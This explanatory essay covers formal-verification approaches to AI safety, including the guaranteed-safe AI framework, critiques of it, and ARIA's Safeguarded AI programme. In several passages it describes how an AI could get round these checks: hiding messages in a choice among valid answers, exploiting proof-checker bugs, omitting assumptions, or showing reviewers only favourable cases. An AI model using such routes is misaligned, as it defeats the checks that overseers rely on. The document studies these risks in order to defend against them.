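One of the eight examples in the 2024 paper is using a language model to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and has none of the listed kinds of security flaw. The world model needs to cover only the inputs that the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The general problem is still hard because the two programs may have very different structures, but the C code supplies most of the specification. A faithful translation therefore also reproduces any error in the C code that is not on the list.

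In another example, a household robot must clean, tidy, fetch things, adapt to each person's needs and ensure that no one comes to harm. Its world model covers the layouts of homes and the robot's physical limits, but harm also depends on facts that no floor plan contains, such as whether a toddler is asleep under the blanket the robot is about to pick up. For a medical adviser, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of the human body and of the environmental causes of disease. The adviser's specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which a verifier cannot check as written. Better theorem provers would help with the translation from C to Rust now, but they would help with the robot and the medical adviser only after someone had turned these descriptions into mathematics.

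### Szegedy's training loop

Dalrymple and colleagues would build the verifier by training AI with a method from Christian Szegedy, another co-author. Language models extract definitions and statements from the mathematics and computer science literature and translate them into formal language. Several of the fund's grants support this translation, called autoformalization. Meanwhile, a prover learns from existing formal proofs. The translator and the prover then train together. The translator writes a formal statement, the prover tries to prove it, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Each accepted proof becomes training data for the prover. The translation becomes training data for the translator if the formal statement also helps prove other statements, as the original does in the literature.

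The requirement that a statement be useful guards against translations that are wrong but easy to prove. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes means that for every number *n* there is a larger prime:

∀*n* ∃*p* (*p* > *n* and *p* is prime)

A careless translator might leave out the condition that *p* is prime and write ∀*n* ∃*p* (*p* > *n*). This statement is true and takes one line to prove, but it is useless in any later argument that needs a prime.

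Dalrymple and colleagues thought this training would be fairly safe, because an AI that only read mathematics and added to a library of formal facts would know little about the outside world. But the best results now come from general-purpose models, which know a great deal about the world. A correct answer from one of them could carry a hidden message or side effect even if the trusted kernel accepts its proof. Ammann would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. A weaker rule would limit the number of acceptable answers. An AI that picks freely among 1,024 acceptable answers can convey 10 bits of information, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

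Szegedy's loop needs the kind of tools and data that the fund pays for, but it helps with the verifier rather than the world model. A world model needs facts that the mathematical literature does not record, such as how often a door sensor fails. To build world models, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write readable probabilistic programs, or training neural networks to estimate which theories best fit the data. They expect accuracy to be a main difficulty with the programs, and warn that models learned from data often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

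### How errors in the world model add up

The paper includes a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. Suppose a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, whatever has happened before. The probability that the AI meets the specification in the real world is then at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

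If *ε* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this comes to 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If *ε* is one in a million, it is about 99.9 per cent. Even a perfect proof would not change these figures. The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the guarantee does not cover cases where the model is wrong.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and a million in a little over a day. Over a million steps, even an error rate of one in a million per step guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of no error. The error rate *ε* may also not stay constant, because an AI that searches hard for the best plan may find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

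Shorter periods of operation help to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited time and then either pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Ammann describes a design in which a simple backup controller can take over from a more capable one. The verifier only has to show that the next few steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. With *ε* at 0.001, ten steps keep the guarantee at 99 per cent. But a hundred such periods still add up to 1,000 steps, so the gain depends on detecting errors in the world model while the backup can still act. The verifier also relies on the world model to predict whether the backup can recover.

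### Dickson's objections and the DNA synthesis machine

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon have world models good enough for the most serious threats. A recurring example is proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful.

Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols, not to the machine. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, but their guarantee did not cover the landing on Mars, or even a short circuit in the computer. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software.

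He also thinks that harm is too complex to model. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting measurements, and a years-long Google project had mapped only about a millionth of one brain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, even with perfect physics, one cannot tell whether a molecule is toxic without such facts about human cells.

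Dickson does not expect AI to fill these gaps in time. He grants that AI helps with proofs, but he thinks AI of expert ability would not transform the modelling, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on it. Superintelligent AI might, but by then the danger would have arrived. Events since 2024 fit his distinction between proving and modelling fairly well, since AI has become much better at proofs than at specifications.

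Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. He concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to its machine, but accepts that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

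### How the framework's supporters reply

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. This last argument is weak because an attacker needs to understand only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try.

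Omohundro has a better answer to the demand for simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring has a constant total energy *E*, and the energy stored in the spring, ½*kx*<sup>2</sup>, can never exceed that total. This proves that the weight stays within √(2*E*/*k*) of its resting point, without simulating its motion. But the proof relies on a conservation law, and nobody knows a comparable law that separates harmful DNA from harmless DNA.

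Ammann proposes an overapproximation instead. For each protein that a virus could make, researchers would model whether it can help the virus through the membrane of a human cell, which requires simulating only a tiny patch of membrane. If no protein can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The scheme covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell.

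Ammann also objects that Dickson allows for nothing between certainty and a rough estimate, even though a proof can show, for example, that the risk is at most 1 per cent. The objection is logically correct, and such a bound would be useful for random equipment failures, but it would be less useful against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt to obtain a pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

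### The version of the claim that survives

A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that he had attacked a much stronger proposal than the real one. The 2024 paper does list, among its easier goals, synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for recognizing them, without simulating bodies. But Dickson's criticism is fair for the paper's detailed example of DNA screening, which is more ambitious. It calls for a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and for an AI that can verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

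The narrower proposal has gaps of its own. A machine that refuses the smallpox genome might accept a slightly altered copy, or make it in fragments for the buyer to join. Omohundro's version avoids this by requiring permission for everything:

for every sequence *s*, if the machine makes *s*, then an authorized body has signed *s*

Engineers could prove this about the machine's software with existing methods, but the machine would also need the tamper-detecting hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. The proof no longer covers whether a sequence is dangerous. That judgment has to come from a committee or a government database, much as committees already approve work in high-security laboratories. The committee can be wrong, and Dickson's objection about the physical machine still applies. But the guarantee is useful, and this is the version of the claim that can still be defended.

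The same distinction applies to software. Another commenter thought it realistic to prove that a program does what its author wants, even under attack, but far harder to prove that it harms nothing else. A series of innocent requests might set off an unknown bug in someone else's database, so the proof would have to account for every such bug on the internet.

Ammann accepts much of this restriction. She considers the framework a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but a good fit for power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate. Dalrymple and colleagues also think secure logins, remote off switches and verified sensors may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans are not. They recommend the framework as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing, and hope costs will fall because developers could reuse specifications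 for new AI systems.

One critic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann replies to this sort of criticism that protecting infrastructure would itself limit what a hostile AI or person could do. That is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but it is far from a guarantee about the AI. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks the framework merely moves the problem into the world model, and would rather have researchers study the threats directly.

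### Impossibility arguments

Two later papers claim that mathematics rules out guarantees for general AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

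Their proof uses a program *G* that consults the AI system, *A*, about itself:

```text
program G:
    if A(G) = "always halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

In the simplest case, *A* always produces some answer. If it answers that *G* always halts, *G* loops forever and the answer is false. A safe *A* never gives this answer, so *G* halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can conclude from this that *G* halts, but *A* cannot give that answer. Retraining *A* to handle *G* produces a new system, for which there is a new program that causes the same problem.

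This result does not rule out systems that engineers design to be verifiable. Such a system does not need to judge every program. If its verifier cannot determine whether a program is safe, the program does not run, so the system will sometimes refuse safe programs. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as a worst case and acknowledge that looser definitions of safety and trust may be enough in practice.

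In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) assumes a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. The argument builds on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The paper extends this to self-modification and concludes that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system will keep its safety status after its next change. A single fixed, finite system can still be checked in principle, though the check may take impractically long.

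Omohundro had already answered the general form of this argument in his replies to Dickson. He wrote that nobody needs an algorithm that works for all software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Proof-carrying code also avoids the difficulty with self-modification. If the running version has a valid proof, and the computer starts a new version only after checking a proof for it, then by induction every version that runs meets the specification, and nobody has to predict what the next one will be. This assumes that the AI cannot alter the checker and that the world model stays accurate. Gumbau Mezquita considers proof-carrying code a trade-off, because the system must halt after each change until it passes the check, and it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

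## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

David "davidad" Dalrymple, the lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", also had public money to try out the framework. He was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund research "at the edge of what is scientifically and technologically possible" (ARIA, 2025). His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

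### The gatekeeper plan

The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets an AI system act only within proved safety limits. One candidate application was balancing an electricity grid, where a controller must keep matching supply to demand.

Engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and write a specification, with help from AI of roughly human ability. People would review every change to either, much as programmers review each other's code. More capable AI would then train a controller and search for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every condition the model allows. A formally verified proof checker would check the proof, and only a controller whose proof passed would run the grid. This keeps AI that is much cleverer than people away from the model and the specification, which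 people have to trust without a proof.

Dalrymple gave an example of a safety specification:

P(someone comes to harm who would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The controller's results are compared with what would happen if it did nothing, so a storm that would have cut off a hospital anyway does not count against it. A controller that always does nothing would pass this test, so Dalrymple's plan adds a second specification for success at the task.

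ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first would build mathematical tools so that engineers who are not mathematicians could specify what safety means for a real system. The second, machine learning, would train a controller that came with a proof and still outperformed unverified ones in simulation. The third, applications, would put such a system into service, since businesses might prefer ordinary AI even if a safer kind worked. Dalrymple wanted the tools in the open but the machine learning under tight security, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also help someone who specified an attack.

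He also hoped that rival developers and governments would agree to use their strongest AI only behind gatekeepers. Nobody wants to accept such limits alone and fall behind, but in his simplified game-theoretic model, a stable agreement becomes possible if defences against rogue AI can be ready within 15 years and the restricted AI earns more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime. Each side could check the others' proofs, perhaps with cryptography that confirms a proof without revealing the system behind it.

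### Why the plan changed

Nine teams across the UK won grants for the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned a single award of £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a non-profit organisation. Up to five teams had three and a half months to prepare full proposals for this award, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

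Dalrymple cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the award immediately, and the money went to the tools instead.

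His forecast has held up well for proof search, since general-purpose models now solve nearly all short verification tasks when given a specification. It is less obvious that AI companies will do the rest. The award would also have paid for a method of training neural networks that are easy to verify, and a company that sells chatbots has little reason to develop one. The original plan called for a diverse board to decide which results were safe to release, and commercial labs have no obligation to follow it.

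Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, gives another reason for the change, which is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026. ARIA had also dropped the next round of applications in fields such as energy and medicine. The agency explains on its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that it no longer believes developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. The applications would have demonstrated a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that demonstration is much less useful if anyone can use a comparable model without a gatekeeper.

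The programme now aims at societal resilience, which means making it harder for anyone's AI to do serious damage. Dalrymple's thesis had included this aim alongside the plan to restrain AI itself. On its own, the aim is less ambitious, because it doesn't make a hostile AI any less hostile. But it doesn't depend on an agreement, since a water company that installs verified software is better protected whatever foreign governments and AI companies do.

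Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, is now its director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. The existing application projects are continuing until their planned end. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

### Tools for many AI agents

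Ammann wants small groups of people to direct large numbers of AI agents that write models, code and proofs in parallel. Today's proof assistants suit human authors who work on text files. She proposes something closer to a database, in which each agent works on its own copy and later merges its results with the others'. The database could require a proof before accepting a change.

Suppose one agent proves that a program never holds more than 100 messages in memory, while another raises the limit to 200 to make the program faster. If they edited different files, comparing the text would show no conflict. The proposed database would reject the combined version, because the proof no longer holds, and would report which rule the change had broken.

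Agents need a language that can describe a power grid before they can prove anything about one. A model of a grid has to cover continuously varying currents, switches that are either on or off, and unpredictable weather, and engineers normally use different mathematics for each. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA wants these teams to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages that can combine these different kinds of model. At least seven of the projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

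### Certificates for neural controllers

Proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. Ammann instead proposes having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees stability and is much easier to check than to find.

The standard example is a Lyapunov function, such as the energy of a pendulum swinging with friction. The energy only falls, and it reaches its minimum when the pendulum hangs still at the bottom. That is enough to show where the pendulum will end up, without calculating its path. The pendulum's distance from its lowest point wouldn't be enough on its own, because it rises and falls as the pendulum swings.

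A Lyapunov function *V* does the same job for other systems. It is zero in the desired state, such as a grid running steadily at 50 hertz, and positive in every other state. The controller must reduce *V* at every step. If, for example,

*V*(next state) ≤ 0.9 × *V*(present state)

holds in every state, then after 50 steps *V* is at most 0.9<sup>50</sup> of its starting value, or about half of 1 per cent.

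Engineers can seldom write down a suitable *V* for a complicated controller, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as *V*. A checker must then confirm that the inequality holds for every state, since testing only a sample could miss violations. One method divides the possible states into small boxes and calculates the worst possible result in each. If a box fails, the training program uses states from it as new examples and tries again.

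Systems with random disturbances need a different certificate, called a supermartingale. In a simple version, *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is then at most the starting value of *V*. If *V* starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1 per cent, however long the system runs. This is a Level 9 guarantee on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, provided that real disturbances are no larger than the modelled ones.

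Size is the main practical difficulty. With 100 intervals for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 boxes, and a system with ten has 10<sup>20</sup>. Checkers can use larger boxes where the inequality holds easily, but a national grid has far more than ten variables. Researchers therefore have to certify a large system in parts and prove that the parts remain safe together, which is one reason ARIA funds theory of how models combine.

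### Auditing the specifications

As AI takes over the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Expert readers missed dozens of weak specifications in VeriContest. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For the sorting program that returned an empty list, such a tool could have shown the author that output to accept or reject.

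ARIA also funds work on who should decide what a specification requires. The operators of a grid, the hospitals it supplies and the people who pay for it may accept different risks, and mathematics does not determine whose preference should prevail. Ammann wants methods for groups like these to deliberate and combine their preferences.

### The verified firewall and HACMS

Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall would secure one such connection between two points.

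Ammann has since made cybersecurity the programme's first application. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage against attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. Such attacks work by making code behave in ways its designers did not intend, so if a proof confines the code to its intended behaviour, the attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA estimates that these attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers.

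The best evidence for the approach comes from HACMS, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led it. Researchers built vehicle control software with formally verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, and tested it on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann writes that expert attackers could not break the helicopter's flight-control software. That is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers were free to exploit anything the specification had missed. But it shows only that those attackers failed without today's AI to help them look for flaws.

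Verification remained labour-intensive after HACMS. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a system of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can remove most of this labour.

In one encouraging case mentioned in Ammann's letter, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is an achievement for such widely used software, but the proof is incomplete as a security guarantee because it covers only files that the library itself compressed, and an attacker might send a corrupt one.

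### Builders and attackers

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build verified software, and one "red team", which attacks it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches. The red team then has a week to break it, and the blue team uses the last week to study the results and choose its next target. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in use.

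One of ARIA's example targets has much the same purpose as Dalrymple's firewall. WireGuard is a program that makes encrypted connections between computers, and the proposed software would control which devices may connect to which. Its basic security property is that, for any two devices *a* and *b*,

*a* can reach *b* only if the access policy permits it

Software that blocks every connection has this property too. ARIA also asks that the software set up every connection the policy authorizes, which changes "only if" to "if and only if". The design assumes that whoever issues device identities is reliable, so an attacker who obtains a false identity can still get in. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule about valid credentials had a similar gap. ARIA does require teams to state such assumptions and publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for what is missing.

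ARIA also invites teams to verify proof checkers. An AI searching hard for a way to satisfy a checker may find a bug in it and produce an accepted "proof" of something false. Trusted kernels are small partly to make such bugs rare, but as more systems depend on them, a single bug could do more damage.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, one more than the maximum in the original call. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so even those teams have had time for little more than one cycle. ARIA is still accepting applications from blue teams.

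In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from its research area Mathematics for Safe AI into a new one, Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note on the page for *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), the old area's remit continues in full and no active funding changed.

The new area does bring the programme closer to work on physical security. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes 11 small projects outside Ammann's portfolio. Some of them investigate whether markers deep inside a component can prove where it came from. If that works, it could help with Dickson's objection that a buyer cannot tell whether a machine is the one its proof describes.

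### Comparison with the AI for Math Fund

Both the AI for Math Fund and Safeguarded AI pay for open tools that help AI produce checkable proofs. The fund aims to speed up mathematical discovery, with any benefit to AI safety incidental, while ARIA wants to use the proofs to protect software and infrastructure. The fund therefore pays mainly for provers, mathematical datasets and the translation of mathematics into Lean, while ARIA pays for things a mathematician rarely needs, such as models of physical systems and attacks on the finished product.

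The fund and ARIA also expect different things from the leading AI companies. The fund looks for work that no single company has reason to pay for, including producing training data. Since the change of course, ARIA has relied on those companies to supply the AI and hopes they will train future models on its tools. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says the companies are eager for difficult new tasks. He adds that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true as long as the AI cannot choose its own specification.

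The LessWrong critics of the fund could make the same complaint about ARIA with more justification, because ARIA openly intends its tools to improve the reasoning of frontier models. Dalrymple would presumably reply that better models make the tools more useful for defence, but AI companies can use the improved reasoning for anything.

ARIA builds on the kind of research that the fund supports. Ammann's reading list includes two AI theorem provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* has 15 seed grants of up to £500,000 each, and two of them fund software verification benchmarks, FV-Spec and SFBench. Such benchmarks help fill the gap in verified software that Tegmark and Omohundro identified in 2023.

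The University of York has grants from both funders, but for different people. Radu Calinescu leads an ARIA project on modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour, while Ribeiro and Soboczenski hold the fund's grant for reactive programs. Ribeiro, Soboczenski, Barrett, Buzzard and Viazovska lead none of ARIA's 22 theory projects or 15 seed grants.

### Ammann's doubts about the method

Ammann does not know how fast verification will spread from software to physical systems, or who will maintain the tools after the programme ends. She also wants a regulator to have good reason to believe that a supplier's proof applies to the system on sale. If the proof reveals trade secrets, the supplier may need a way to convince the regulator without disclosing the proof.

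Her most serious doubt is about the AI agents. The kernel can check their proofs, but she also wants agents to help people write models and specifications and find hidden assumptions. A hostile agent could leave out the assumption that a door sensor is accurate, or show reviewers only the cases in which a weak specification looks sound. The kernel would accept the resulting proof, and the system could still fail.

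Ammann therefore acknowledges that the benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. The programme is monitoring whether it should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Tegmark and Omohundro wanted limits that hold whatever an AI is trying to do, but ARIA's method provides them only once people have the right specification and world model. Dalrymple's original plan reduced the risk from misaligned AI by letting only AI of roughly human ability help with those parts. That restriction hinders the work if it needs stronger models, and even an AI of human ability can mislead a tired reviewer.
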